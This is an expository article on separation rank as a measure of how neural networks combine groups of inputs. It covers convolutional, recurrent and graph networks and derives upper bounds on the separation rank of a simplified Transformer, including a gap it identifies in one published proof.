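# Separation rank: measuring how neural networks combine their inputs, and bounding what Transformers can compute in context

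## Separation rank and the simplified Transformer

Separation rank measures how strongly a function mixes two groups of its inputs. It is the smallest number of products that add up exactly to the function, where each product multiplies a quantity computed from the first group alone by a quantity computed from the second group alone. If the rank is one, the function processes the two groups separately and then multiplies the results.

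Separation rank comes from numerical analysis. Deep learning theorists adopted it because a neural network is a function of many inputs, and a language model's inputs are pieces of text that it has to relate to one another. *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) proved upper and lower bounds on the separation rank of a simplified version of the Transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Two functions with different separation ranks cannot be equal, so such bounds can show that a small network cannot reproduce a larger one, however long it is trained. This is the case when the larger network's function has a higher separation rank than the small network can reach with any setting of its weights.

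### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of d_x numbers, where d_x is the network's width. The context length, N, is the number of tokens the model processes together.

The N vectors then pass through L layers, where L is the depth. Each layer turns the N vectors into N new ones of the same width, so each position in the text keeps its own vector, which gradually picks up information from other positions through self-attention. The layer multiplies each position's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of query i with every key j (multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results), which gives one score for each pair of positions. In an ordinary Transformer, the scores then go through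 a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides each exponential by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The result for position i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

A layer runs H copies of this procedure, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. Each head works with shorter vectors of d_a = d_x/H numbers, and a fourth matrix maps its result back to width d_x before the layer adds the heads' results together. BERT-base, a Transformer that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, 12 heads in each layer and a width of 768, so each head works with vectors of 64 numbers (Cirrincione, 2026, *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*). The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers and a width of 12,288.

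The layer has three more components. A feed-forward step multiplies each position's vector by two more matrices, with a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A residual connection (also called a skip connection) adds a step's input back to its output. Layer normalisation rescales each vector. All three act on one position at a time, so information moves between positions only in the attention step.

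### From the rank of a matrix to the rank of a function

Multiplying a column of m numbers by a row of n numbers gives an m-by-n matrix in which every entry is one number from the column times one number from the row. A multiplication table is an example. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of these column-times-row products that add up to it. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) starts from the same sum to extend the idea to arrays with more than two indices. An addition table, with i + j in row i and column j, has rank 2 because one product supplies the i and the other supplies the j. A square table with 1s down the diagonal and 0s elsewhere has rank equal to its number of rows, the maximum for a square table of that size.

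Separation rank carries this over from tables to functions. Let f be a function with a single number as output, and split its inputs into two groups, A and B. Then sep(f; A, B) is the smallest R for which there are functions g_1, …, g_R of A alone and h_1, …, h_R of B alone with

f(A, B) = g_1(A) h_1(B) + g_2(A) h_2(B) + … + g_R(A) h_R(B)

for every setting of the inputs. The function that is zero everywhere has separation rank 0. If A and B each have finitely many settings, f is just a table, and the definition gives back the ordinary matrix rank. The one-sided functions may be as complicated as one likes, and a very elaborate computation inside group A adds nothing to the count. Only the traffic across the split costs terms.

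Some small cases, with x as group A and y as group B:

| Function | As a sum of products | Separation rank |
|---|---|---|
| xy | x · y | 1 |
| exp(x + y) | exp(x) · exp(y) | 1 |
| x + y | x · 1 + 1 · y | 2 |
| sin(x + y) | sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y | 2 |
| (x + y)² | x² · 1 + 2x · y + 1 · y² | 3 |
| exp(xy) | no finite sum | infinite |

The number of terms in each sum in the middle column is only an upper bound on the rank. To show that the rank equals that number, we must also rule out a shorter sum. For x + y, a shorter sum would be a single product, so suppose x + y = g(x)h(y). Setting x = y = 0 gives g(0)h(0) = 0, so g(0) or h(0) is 0. Then g(0)h(1) or g(1)h(0) is also 0, but both must equal 1, so x + y has rank 2.

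The values of (x + y)² at x, y = 0, 1, 2 form a table with rows (0, 1, 4), (1, 4, 9) and (4, 9, 16). A sum of two products of the form f(x)g(y) would give a table of rank at most 2, but this table has rank 3 because its determinant, −8, is nonzero. So (x + y)² needs at least three such products. The lower-bound proofs for Transformers use the same method on far larger tables, called grid tensors.

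The function in the last line of the table, exp(xy), expands to 1 + xy + x²y²/2 + …, with one new product for every power, and no rearrangement makes the sum finite. This matters for Transformers because softmax computes exponentials of products of queries and keys. Polynomials are far easier to handle because each term is already a product of an A part and a B part, so the separation rank is at most the number of terms, which is finite.

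### What a rank of 1 rules out

If f(A, B) = g(A)h(B), then changing A multiplies all the values of f over B by one common factor. Suppose a function scores whether a subject agrees with a verb, giving 1 to "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark" and 0 to the two mismatched pairs. The 2-by-2 table of these scores has rank 2, so a single product cannot produce it. Giving 1 to both correct pairs requires all four factors to be nonzero, which makes the scores of the mismatched pairs nonzero too.

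Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, write that a function of separation rank 1 cannot take into account whether the values in the two groups are consistent. They compare this to statistical independence. If f is a joint probability density, a rank of 1 means that it factors into a density for A and a density for B, so A and B are independent. Levine and colleagues repeat both points for Transformers.

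This is exact for probabilities but a bit loose for functions that can go negative. If matching pairs score +1 and mismatched pairs score −1, the subject-verb table is a single product, with +1 for each singular word and −1 for each plural word. It therefore has rank 1, even though its sign shows whether the subject and verb agree. Adding a constant to a function can also change its rank by one, which accounts for the difference in rank between the two versions of the table. Small values of separation rank therefore don't deserve much interpretation. A bound on separation rank also restricts the exact values a network can produce, which is weaker than restricting the yes-or-no decisions someone might read off their sign. The theorems about Transformers concern ranks that grow exponentially or faster, so a shift of one doesn't matter there, but the limitation about signs still applies.

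Cohen and Shashua relate the separation rank of a function f to its distance from the closest separable function, meaning one of rank 1. They measure this distance in the mean-square sense and divide it by the size of f. If f has rank R, the result is at most √(1 − 1/R), or about 0.71 at rank 2, because f splits into R mutually perpendicular pieces of rank 1, and the largest must carry at least 1/R of the squared size. The rank gives no general lower bound, since a function can have a huge separation rank and still be very close to a separable one when nearly all of its terms are tiny. An approximate version of the measure accounts for this by ignoring differences below a chosen error.

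### Where the measure came from

Beylkin and Mohlenkamp (2002), in *Numerical operator calculus in higher dimensions*, introduced separation rank to make calculations with functions of many variables practical. Storing a function of d variables on a grid with n points in each direction takes n^d numbers, which is too many once d is more than a handful. Physicists had long avoided this problem by separation of variables, looking only for solutions of the form φ_1(x_1) · φ_2(x_2) · … · φ_d(x_d), but if the best such product was too inaccurate, they had no way to improve it. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp allowed a sum of r such products, called r the separation rank, and did all their arithmetic on the one-variable factors, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to d. In one test they computed the lowest-energy state of a simplified system of 30 electrons in a few hours on a desktop computer.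 They estimated that a direct method would have needed on the order of 10^80 operations.

Their definition separates all d variables of a function, while the later definition above splits them into two groups. Theirs also allowed a set error from the start. The function sin(x_1 + … + x_d) shows how much the first difference matters. The familiar angle formulas write it as a sum of 2^(d−1) products of one-variable functions, but Beylkin and Mohlenkamp's algorithm produced an identity that needs only d. If the same variables are split into two groups, two products are enough for any d, by the formula in the table. The example also shows that the first decomposition that comes to mind may use far more terms than necessary.

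Beylkin and Mohlenkamp valued a low separation rank because it reduced computation. Cohen and Shashua instead valued a high one. They studied a class of convolutional networks for images, divided the image patches into two groups, and interpreted a high separation rank as the capacity to model strong correlation between the groups. Other researchers extended this to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, and Levine and colleagues were the first to apply it to Transformers. Their 2020 paper takes arbitrary vectors as inputs, while *Which transformer architecture fits my data?* (2021) uses the same definition for functions of vocabulary tokens. In *The Inductive Bias of In-Context Learning* (2021), Levine, Wies and colleagues applied it to pairs of sentences that appear in the same training example or in different ones.

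Later work applies separation rank to other architectures. *Transformer Vs. MLP-Mixer* (2022) uses it to compare Transformers with an architecture that mixes positions with fixed weights instead of attention. Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, uses it for networks that operate on graphs, and notes that physicists commonly use the same quantity to measure quantum entanglement between two parts of a system.

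### The simplified self-attention layer

Levine and colleagues remove the softmax, the ReLU and the layer normalisation. Without its ReLU the feed-forward step is only a matrix multiplication, and they absorb it into the head's output matrix. They set the residual connection aside too, and show in an appendix that restoring it changes their upper bounds very little. Write x_1, …, x_N for the vectors that enter the layer, and Q_h, K_h, V_h and O_h for the query, key, value and output matrices of head h. The new vector at position i is then

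y_i = Σ_h Σ_j ⟨Q_h x_i, K_h x_j⟩ O_h V_h x_j

where h runs over the H heads, j runs over the N positions, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. In words: for each head and each position j, compute the score of the pair (i, j), multiply the value at j by that score as it stands, map the result back to full width, and add everything up. The scores can be negative and need not add up to 1. Whether results about this layer carry over to a network with its softmax in place is a separate question, and the theorems themselves do not settle it.

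The formula contains x_i once, in the query, and x_j twice, in the key and the value. Every entry of y_i is therefore a sum of terms that each multiply three input numbers, which makes it a polynomial of degree 3. Levine and colleagues warn that their network is "by no means a linear mapping", although the literature sometimes describes such networks as "linearized". Doubling all the inputs multiplies y_i by 8, whereas it would only double the output of a linear map.

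Each additional layer triples the degree. The second layer multiplies together a query, a key and a value that each already have degree 3 in the original inputs, so its output has degree 9. After L layers the degree is 3^L, which is 531,441 at BERT-base's depth of 12.

The proofs also need to know how many positions the network sums over at once. One layer has a single sum, over j. In a two-layer network, each of the three copies of the first layer's output brings a sum of its own and the second layer adds one more, which makes four. A third layer takes the number to 3 · 4 + 1 = 13. In general the output is a sum over C = (3^L − 1)/2 positions. Each of these contributes two factors to every term, and the output position i contributes one, so the degree is 2C + 1, which is 3^L again. (In one proof sketch Levine and colleagues give the degree as 3^L − 1, which leaves out the factor from position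 i; the full formula in their appendix has it.)

All of this is visible in the smallest possible network, which has width 1, one head, and every weight equal to 1, so each vector is a single number. Let S be the sum of the squares of all N inputs. The first layer turns x_i into x_i · S. The second layer multiplies x_i · S by the sum of the squares of the first layer's outputs, which is S³, and gives x_i · S⁴. The third layer gives x_i · S¹³. The exponents 1, 4 and 13 are the values of C.

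If position i is in group A, and S_A and S_B are the sums of the squares from groups A and B, then S = S_A + S_B. The binomial formula expands x_i · (S_A + S_B)^C into C + 1 products, one for each power of S_B from 0 to C. All of them are needed, because no power of S_A or of S_B is a linear combination of the others. The separation rank of this network is therefore C + 1, which is 2 after one layer, 5 after two and 14 after three. At depth 12 it is 265,721, even though the network's vectors hold one number each.

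Separation rank applies to functions with a single output, but wider networks have d_x numbers at every position. The theorems therefore bound the separation rank of one of the d_x coordinates at a single output position i, as a function of all N input vectors.

### Two other quantities called rank

In research on Transformers, "rank" has at least two other meanings, and it is easy to apply a conclusion about one to another by mistake.

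One is the rank of a head's weight matrices. A head's score for a pair of tokens depends on the query and key matrices only through their combined product, a d_x-by-d_x matrix of rank at most d_a. In BERT-base, that rank is at most 64 out of a possible 768. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) explains that this "low-rank bottleneck" prevents a head from using even the plain dot product of two token vectors as its score. In its experiments, Transformers failed at in-context regression, where the model must infer a numerical relation from example pairs in its input, unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the data dimension. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites a related limit, that a head whose dimension is smaller than the context length cannot produce every possible pattern of attention weights. The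 rank of the combined matrix is a property of the parameters, but it equals the separation rank of a single score ⟨Q_h x, K_h y⟩, taken as a function of two tokens x and y. The two ranks no longer match once a layer multiplies scores by values and further layers multiply the results.

The other is the rank of the token representations. When a network processes one text, the N vectors that come out of a layer form the rows of a matrix. Dong and colleagues proved in *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) that in a network of pure attention, with no skip connections and no feed-forward steps, this matrix approaches rank 1 doubly exponentially fast as depth grows. The vectors at all positions end up pointing in one direction, and the differences between tokens are lost. Real Transformers have skip connections, and Cirrincione argues that these are enough to obstruct the collapse in all but exceptional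 cases, even without the feed-forward steps. The skip connections must be strong enough, however. To study the collapse in small Transformers, *Force without transmission* (2026) induces it by weakening the skip connection.

Rank collapse is the easiest to confuse with separation rank, because Levine and colleagues prove that the separation rank of a sufficiently wide network grows doubly exponentially with depth, and rank collapse is a fall at the same kind of rate. The two results are compatible because rank collapse concerns the vectors produced by a single text, while separation rank concerns how the output varies over all possible inputs. In the network of width 1 worked out above, the representations form a single column of numbers, so their matrix never has a rank above 1 at any layer, and the weight matrices are single numbers, also of rank 1. The network's separation rank still climbs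 from 2 to 5 to 14.

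## Choosing how to split the inputs

The separation rank of a function depends on how the inputs are divided between groups A and B. Take f = (x_1 + x_2)(x_3 + x_4). If group A contains x_1 and x_2, f is a single product and has rank 1. If group A contains x_1 and x_3, f becomes x_1x_3 · 1 + x_1 · x_4 + x_3 · x_2 + 1 · x_2x_4. No shorter sum gives the same function, so the rank is 4. A division of the inputs into two groups is called a partition, and it is balanced if the groups are the same size. In a neural network, the order in which the layers combine the inputs largely determines which partitions can have a high rank.

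### Convolutional networks

Cohen and Shashua worked this out for convolutional networks that process an image as N patches. The network first computes M features of each patch. Layer l then computes r_l weighted sums of the features, called channels, at every location. It pools each channel by multiplying together the values from four locations, whereas ordinary convolutional networks take their maximum or average. After L = log_4 N layers, numbered from 0, a single location remains, and the output is a weighted sum of its r_(L−1) channels.

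Number the patches so that the first pooling step combines patches 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and so on, and the second combines 1 to 16. Let S be the number of groups of four that have patches on both sides of the partition. The highest rank the network can reach is then at least

min(r_0, M)^S

and almost every setting of the weights reaches the highest rank. The upper bound builds up layer by layer. A single patch gets the value c = 1. A group of 4^l patches, with a of them in A and b in B, gets

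c = min( M^min(a,b), r_(l−1) · c_1 c_2 c_3 c_4 )

where c_1 to c_4 are the values of the four smaller groups inside it. The value for the whole image bounds the rank. A group that lies entirely on one side has min(a, b) = 0, so its value is 1.

If the network pools 2-by-2 blocks, the odd-numbered and even-numbered patches form a checkerboard. This partition divides every block between A and B, so S = N/4 and the rank is exponential in the number of patches. If A is instead the top half of the image and B the bottom half, each quadrant lies entirely on one side, and the rank is at most r_(L−1). This is because each channel in the last layer multiplies one number from each quadrant, which gives a function of the top half times a function of the bottom half, and the network adds up only r_(L−1) of these products. The networks that Cohen and Shashua trained on 32-by-32 images had 1,024 patches,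 two features and at most 128 channels. Their rank is at least 2^256, or about 10^77, for the checkerboard partition and at most 128 for the top-bottom partition.

A different pooling order favours different partitions. If the network pools each location with its mirror images instead of its neighbours, the top-bottom partition divides every group of four and gets the exponential rank. Cohen and Shashua tested this on synthetic images of blobs with holes. One task was to judge how closed a blob was, which depends on neighbouring pixels, and the other its left-right symmetry. Pooling neighbours did much better on the first task, and pooling mirror images did much better on the second. The same happened in networks with ReLU and ordinary pooling, which the theorem doesn't cover. This is decent evidence that the favoured partition matters in practice, although the tasks were designed to depend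 on these correlations.

The rank of a shallow network that pools all the locations at once has the same upper bound, r_0, under every partition. With 4,096 channels, the shallow network reached about 62% accuracy on closedness and 77% on symmetry, less than the deep networks achieved even with the wrong pooling order for the task.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates a hidden state of R numbers after each of its T inputs. Its memory is the obvious thing to ask about, so Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2017), in *On the Long-Term Memory of Deep Recurrent Networks*, put the first T/2 inputs in A and the last T/2 in B. They call the result the Start-End separation rank. Their simplified network multiplies the hidden state and the new input together, entry by entry, after applying a weight matrix to each. (A standard recurrent network adds them and applies a nonlinearity.) With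 M features per input, a one-layer network has

sep = min(R, M^(T/2))

for almost all weights, and a two-layer network has

sep ≥ binom(m + T/2 − 1, T/2), with m = min(M, R)

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

In the one-layer network, the first half of the sequence affects the output only through the R numbers in the hidden state at the midpoint. The output is linear in those numbers, so R products are enough. A second layer receives the first layer's state again at every step. Over the second half, it multiplies in T/2 quantities that are each linear in the midpoint state. This produces every product of T/2 entries of the midpoint state, with repeats allowed, and the binomial counts these products.

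With R = M = 10 and T = 20, one layer gives a rank of 10 and two layers give at least 92,378. Doubling the sequence to T = 40 raises the two-layer bound to about 10 million but leaves the one-layer rank at 10. For three or more layers, Levine and colleagues prove only that the two-layer bound still holds. They conjecture a larger bound, capped at M^(T/2), in which binom(T/2 + L − 2, L − 1) replaces T/2 in the formula.

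They also trained standard recurrent networks, which add rather than multiply, to classify whether the two halves of a string were identical, matched in half their positions or matched nowhere. At one network size, networks with three layers solved the task for strings of 120 characters, while those with one layer solved it only for strings of 40. This agrees with the theorem, but a failure to train could also produce the gap, so the experiment doesn't show that the theorem's mechanism caused it.

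### Graph networks

In a graph network the inputs sit on the vertices of a graph, and each layer updates a vertex's vector from its own and its neighbours' vectors. Razin, in work with Tom Verbin and Nadav Cohen from 2023, found that the rank depends mainly on the number of walks that start at the boundary of the partition, meaning at a vertex with a neighbour on the other side. For a network of depth L and width D that multiplies the neighbours' vectors entry by entry and gives one output for the whole graph,

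log sep ≤ (4w + 1) · log D

where w is the number of such walks with L − 1 steps. Each time the computation carries a vector across the boundary, it can multiply the number of products by D, and w measures how often this happens.

For a three-layer network on four vertices in a line, where staying at a vertex counts as a step, w is 16 if A consists of vertices 1 and 2, and 26 if A consists of vertices 1 and 3. The interleaved partition again has the larger bound. If every vertex is joined to every other, w is 64 for every balanced partition.

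Razin reports that graph networks did better on tasks that needed interaction across partitions with more walks. One can also use the number of walks to decide which edges to delete to save computation. In Razin's experiments, choosing edges this way preserved accuracy markedly better than other methods did.

### Why self-attention has no favourite partition

Self-attention also connects every position to every other. In their 2020 paper on Transformers, Levine and colleagues prove that the simplified Transformer has the same separation rank for every balanced partition. In symbols, their Proposition 1 is

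sep(y; A, B) = sep(y; A′, B′) whenever |A| = |B| = |A′| = |B′| = N/2

where y is any one coordinate of the output at any one position i.

The proof uses the fact that swapping the inputs at two positions other than i leaves the output at i unchanged. This holds for any number of layers, because each layer updates position i by summing over all positions j, and the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. Given two balanced partitions, with i in A and in A′, some rearrangement of the positions turns A into A′ and B into B′ while keeping i in place. Applying it to a sum of R products for the first partition gives a sum of R products for the second, so the second rank is no larger than the first. Exchanging the two partitions gives the opposite inequality, so the ranks are equal. The argument also works for unbalanced partitions, as long as the group containing i has the same size in both.

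Levine and colleagues take this as a reason why self-attention suits language, where related words can be near each other or far apart, because the architecture doesn't fix a pattern of dependencies in advance. But the proposition only shows that the ranks are equal, and they could all be low. The bounds on depth and width address how high they are.

### Causal masks and positional information

Most language models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The layer in Proposition 1 has no mask, although the models that Levine and colleagues trained for their experiments processed text in one direction only. A mask breaks the symmetry from the second layer on, because the first token affects the vectors at all later positions while a late token affects only a few.

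The earlier example of width 1, with every weight equal to 1, is small enough to check by hand. Give it two layers and four inputs, and read the output at position 4. With a mask, the output is

x_4 S_4 · (x_1² S_1² + x_2² S_2² + x_3² S_3² + x_4² S_4²)

where S_j is the sum of the squares of the first j inputs. Sorting the terms by their powers of the group A inputs and computing the ranks of the resulting coefficient tables gives:

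| Partition | Rank without mask | Rank with mask |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 5 | 5 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 5 | 7 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 5 | 9 |

So Proposition 1 fails for at least this masked network, where the interleaved partition has the highest separation rank. The example is far too small to show how much the separation rank differs between partitions in a wide network.

Positional information is less of a problem if the network adds a fixed vector to the input at each position. When the inputs can be any real vectors, this only shifts each input separately, so a function of group A stays a function of group A and the rank doesn't change under any partition. With a finite vocabulary, the symmetry can fail. For example, suppose two tokens are represented by −1 and 1, 2 is added at positions 3 and 4, and the same network has one unmasked layer. The squares at positions 1 and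 2 are then always 1, so the partition {1, 2} and {3, 4} has rank 1, while {1, 3} and {2, 4} has rank 2. Levine and colleagues leave out positional vectors because, they say, these don't affect the analysis at realistic vocabulary sizes. That seems reasonable for added vectors, but the shift argument doesn't extend to rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys inside every layer by an angle that depends on position.

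### Quantum entanglement and the spread of singular values

Physicists describe a quantum system with two parts by a table of numbers, with a row for each configuration of one part and a column for each configuration of the other. The parts are entangled if the table's rank is above 1. Any table is a sum of mutually perpendicular products, and the sizes of these products are its singular values, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … The rank is the number of singular values above zero. The entanglement entropy also depends on their relative sizes. It is −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is σ_k² divided by the sum of all the squares. It is zero for a single product, and for a table of rank R it reaches its maximum, log R, when all R nonzero singular values are equal.

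The spread also determines the relative distance from the closest separable function, which the rank only bounds from above. Cohen and Shashua give it as

D = √(1 − σ_1² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + …))

A table with two equal nonzero singular values and no others has rank 2, D ≈ 0.71 and an entropy of 1 bit. A table with one singular value of 1 and ninety-nine of 0.001 has rank 100, but its D is only about 0.01 and its entropy about 0.002 bits. By these finer measures, the first table is much more entangled. Cohen and Shashua show that their lower bound for deep convolutional networks carries over to D, so that result doesn't depend on many negligible terms. A drawback of the finer measures is that they depend on how much weight each input gets, so they can differ between uniformly random text and real text. The exact rank of a finite table is the same for any weighting that gives every input some weight.

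Tensor networks, also borrowed from physics, give a quick way to estimate a rank. They represent a computation as small arrays joined by links, where each link is an index that the computation sums over. The rank is at most the product of the sizes of the links one has to cut to separate A from B. For a one-layer recurrent network, the arrays form a chain. Separating the first half from the second cuts one link of size R, while separating odd from even positions cuts every link.

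### Matching the partition to the question

The inputs whose relationship is being studied should go on opposite sides of the partition. To study long-term memory, the partition separates the beginning of the sequence from the end, and to study mirror symmetry, it separates one half of the image from the other. A single partition is enough to prove that a network cannot compute a given function, provided the function's separation rank under that partition is higher than the upper bound on the network's rank.

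Suppose the function takes a 20-letter string from a ten-letter alphabet and returns 1 if the string's two halves are identical and 0 otherwise. The network is the one-layer recurrent network with R = M = 10.

| | First half against second half | Odd against even positions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the function | 10^10 | 1 |
| Highest rank of the network | 10 | 10^10 |

The first partition proves that the network cannot compute the function. Under the second, the network appears to have ten billion times the rank it needs. The function compares each position with the one ten places later, and both are odd or both are even, so none of the comparisons crosses the odd-even partition. The network's high rank there comes from its links between adjacent positions, which are no help with this task. (It reaches 10^10 if, for instance, its input matrix is the identity and its hidden matrix is invertible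 with no zero entries.)

Trying more partitions guards against this mistake, but a network can exceed a function's rank under all of them and still be unable to compute it, because the rank counts products regardless of which functions are multiplied. In a masked Transformer, the output position also matters. If every input in group B comes after that position, the output doesn't depend on group B, and the rank is at most 1 at any depth and width.

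## Bounding separation rank from above by counting terms

An upper bound on a network's separation rank must hold for every setting of its weights. To get one, we write the output as a sum of products of one-sided functions and count the products. Changing the weights changes the functions but not the number of products. Levine and colleagues count in two ways for the simplified Transformer, one of which gives the better bound for shallow networks and the other for deep ones.

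The counting relies on three rules. A monomial such as x_1²x_3 has rank 1. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. The rank of a product is at most the product of the ranks, since multiplying a sum of R products by a sum of S products gives a sum of RS products.

The proof sketch in *Which transformer architecture fits my data?* begins with a crude bound that follows from the first two rules. The output is a polynomial of degree 3^L in the N·d_x input numbers, so its rank is at most the number of possible monomials. Our example from here on is a network of width 10 with two heads. At depth 1, there are 11,480 monomials of degree 3 for a text of four tokens and 88,560 for a text of eight. A better count bounds the rank by 12 for a text of any length.

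### Unrolling the layers into a chain

Put the token vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X, with d_x rows and N columns. The simplified attention layer is then

Y = Σ_h O_h V_h X Xᵀ K_hᵀ Q_h X

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Let G = XXᵀ. This is a d_x-by-d_x matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the sum, over all tokens, of coordinate a times coordinate b. At output position i the layer gives

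y_i = Σ_h O_h (V_h G K_hᵀ) Q_h x_i

so the rest of the text affects y_i only through G. The matrix in brackets has d_a rows and d_a columns. Call it a link.

The second layer multiplies Y, Yᵀ and Y, with its own weight matrices in between, and each of the three copies brings one link. Where Y meets Yᵀ, the X at the end of one copy also meets the Xᵀ at the start of the next, and together they make another G and so a fourth link. The X at the end of the third copy supplies x_i. The same happens at every further layer, so the number of links after L layers is C = (3^L − 1)/2, the same as the number of summed positions. Levine and colleagues prove this by induction. Their lemma says that any depth-L network has the form

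y_i = Σ U_0 M_1 M_2 … M_C W_0 x_i, with M_c = U_c G W_cᵀ

The U and W matrices are products of the network's weight matrices, and the sum runs over the H^C ways of choosing one head for each link. At depth 4, the example network is a sum of 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) chains, each with 40 links. Each link is a 5-by-5 matrix.

### Counting the crossings between A and B

G is a sum over tokens, so it equals G_A + G_B, where G_A depends only on the tokens in A and G_B only on those in B. Each link splits the same way. Suppose position i is in A.

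At depth 1 each head has one link. If we take the link's A part, the whole expression is a function of A, which counts as one product (with the constant 1 as the function of B). If we take its B part, five numbers computed from B multiply the five numbers in Q_h x_i, which come from A, giving five products. Each head therefore contributes 6 products, and two heads contribute 12.

In a longer chain, neighbouring links on the same side cost nothing extra. Their matrices multiply into a single matrix that depends on one group only, however many terms that multiplication involves. A cost arises only where the chain crosses from one group to the other, because the d_a numbers on one side of the crossing then have to meet the d_a numbers on the other. Each crossing multiplies the number of products by d_a. There are C places where a crossing can occur, counting the one between the last link and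 x_i, so the number of products for one chain is

Σ_b binom(C, b) · d_a^b = (d_a + 1)^C

where b is the number of crossings. At depth 2, the example network has 1, 20, 150, 500 and 625 products with zero to four crossings, which add up to 6^4 = 1,296. Multiplying by the 2^4 choices of heads gives 20,736. In general, since H·d_a = d_x,

sep ≤ (H(d_a + 1))^C = (d_x + H)^C

The heads contribute a factor of H at every link, even where there is no crossing. Levine and colleagues explain that one choice of head can affect links that aren't next to each other in the chain, so the sum over heads can't be moved inside a one-sided function as the other sums can.

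The bound does not depend on the context length N. Adding tokens to group A adds terms to each entry of G_A, but the entry is still a single function of A, and separation rank does not depend on how complicated the one-sided functions are. This argument requires every position to sum over the same tokens. With a causal mask, each position in the first layer has its own G, and the chain no longer factors in this way.

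### Counting the powers of each coordinate

The exponent C triples with every layer, so (d_x + H)^C soon becomes enormous. In a deep, narrow network, though, the chains multiply together only a few distinct coordinates, each repeated many times. Levine and colleagues' second count uses this repetition.

Write every matrix product out in full. The output becomes a sum of terms of the form

(a constant) · x_(i,α) · G_(a_1 b_1) · G_(a_2 b_2) · … · G_(a_C b_C)

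where x_(i,α) is coordinate α of the vector at position i, and each index runs over the d_x coordinates. The weights now appear only in the constants. So does the choice of heads, which is why H does not appear in the resulting bound.

Levine and colleagues group these terms by how often each coordinate occurs among the 2C indices of the G entries. For a network with two coordinates and two links, one group is "coordinate 1 twice and coordinate 2 twice". The number of groups is the number of ways to write 2C as an ordered sum of d_x whole numbers, zero allowed, which is the multiset coefficient binom(d_x + 2C − 1, 2C). The choice of α contributes a further factor of d_x.

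They then divide each group between A and B. If a coordinate occurs n times, A can supply anywhere from 0 to n of them, which is n + 1 possibilities. The product of these numbers over all coordinates is largest when every coordinate occurs equally often, so it is at most (2C/d_x + 1)^d_x. Finally, A can supply anywhere from 0 to C of the links' tokens, which gives a factor of C + 1. The bound is

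sep ≤ d_x · (C + 1) · binom(d_x + 2C − 1, 2C) · (2C/d_x + 1)^d_x

For the example at depth 4, the four factors are 10, 41, about 6.4 × 10^11 and about 3.5 × 10^9, and their product is about 9.1 × 10^23. The crossing count at the same depth is 12^40, or about 1.5 × 10^43. N again does not appear, because Levine and colleagues combine all terms that differ only in which tokens of A they use into one function of A, and do the same for B.

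### A gap in the second proof

The grouping step wrongly treats all terms with the same powers as multiples of one function. With two coordinates, G_11·G_22 and G_12² both contain each coordinate twice, but for a text of two tokens with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first equals 1 and the second equals 0. One group can therefore contain several independent functions, which the proof counts as one. *Which transformer architecture fits my data?* groups terms by their powers in the same way, so its upper bound has the same problem.

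Counting monomials in the entries of G avoids the gap. G is symmetric, so it has D = d_x(d_x + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 55 at width 10. The output is a sum of terms that each contain one coordinate of x_i and C entries of G. Replace every entry of G by its A part plus its B part and multiply out. Then choose a number s. For the terms with at most s factors from G_B, collect everything that multiplies the same monomial in the entries of G_B into one function of A. The remaining terms have at most C − s − 1 factors from G_A, so collect these by their A side instead, which consists of a monomial in the entries of G_A and one coordinate of x_i. There are binom(D + s, s) monomials of degree at most s in D variables, so

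sep ≤ binom(D + s, s) + d_x · binom(D + C − s − 1, C − s − 1)

for any s from 0 to C − 1, and one can use whichever s gives the smallest result. (If s = C, only the first binomial remains.) At depth 4, s = 20 gives about 2.9 × 10^18. The published figure of 9.1 × 10^23 is therefore still a valid upper bound for the example, although its proof doesn't establish it.

### Which count is lower

The table gives all three counts for width 10 and two heads. "Power count" is the published formula with the gap in its proof, and "entry count" is the one based on the entries of G.

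| Depth | Links C | Crossing count | Power count | Entry count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 6,810 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 20,736 | 4.3 × 10^8 | 2,156 |
| 3 | 13 | 1.07 × 10^14 | 3.6 × 10^15 | 5.5 × 10^8 |
| 4 | 40 | 1.5 × 10^43 | 9.1 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^18 |
| 5 | 121 | 3.8 × 10^130 | 1.2 × 10^33 | 1.7 × 10^34 |

The crossing count is the smaller of the two published formulas up to depth 3, and the power count is smaller from depth 4 on. When the width is large compared with C, the crossing count grows roughly like d_x^C, but the power count grows like d_x^(2C) because it treats both indices of every G entry as free choices. When C is large compared with the width, the crossing count is exponential in C, while the power count is only polynomial in C, with degree about 2d_x. The logarithm of the power count then grows linearly with depth instead of tripling at each layer. This change from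 tripling to linear growth produces the two depth regimes in Levine and colleagues' theorems.

They place the change at L = log_3 d_x. On NeurIPS's review page for the same paper, which uses its other title, *Limits to Depth Efficiencies of Self-Attention* (2020), an anonymous reviewer pointed out that both upper bounds hold at every depth, so the change happens where one becomes smaller than the other. The reviewer calculated that this should come earlier than log_3 d_x, which is right for wide networks. With BERT-base's width of 768 and 12 heads, log_3 d_x is about 6, but the power count is already lower at depth 5, at about 10^336 against 10^350. At width 10, however, the change comes slightly later than log_3 10, which is about 2.1.

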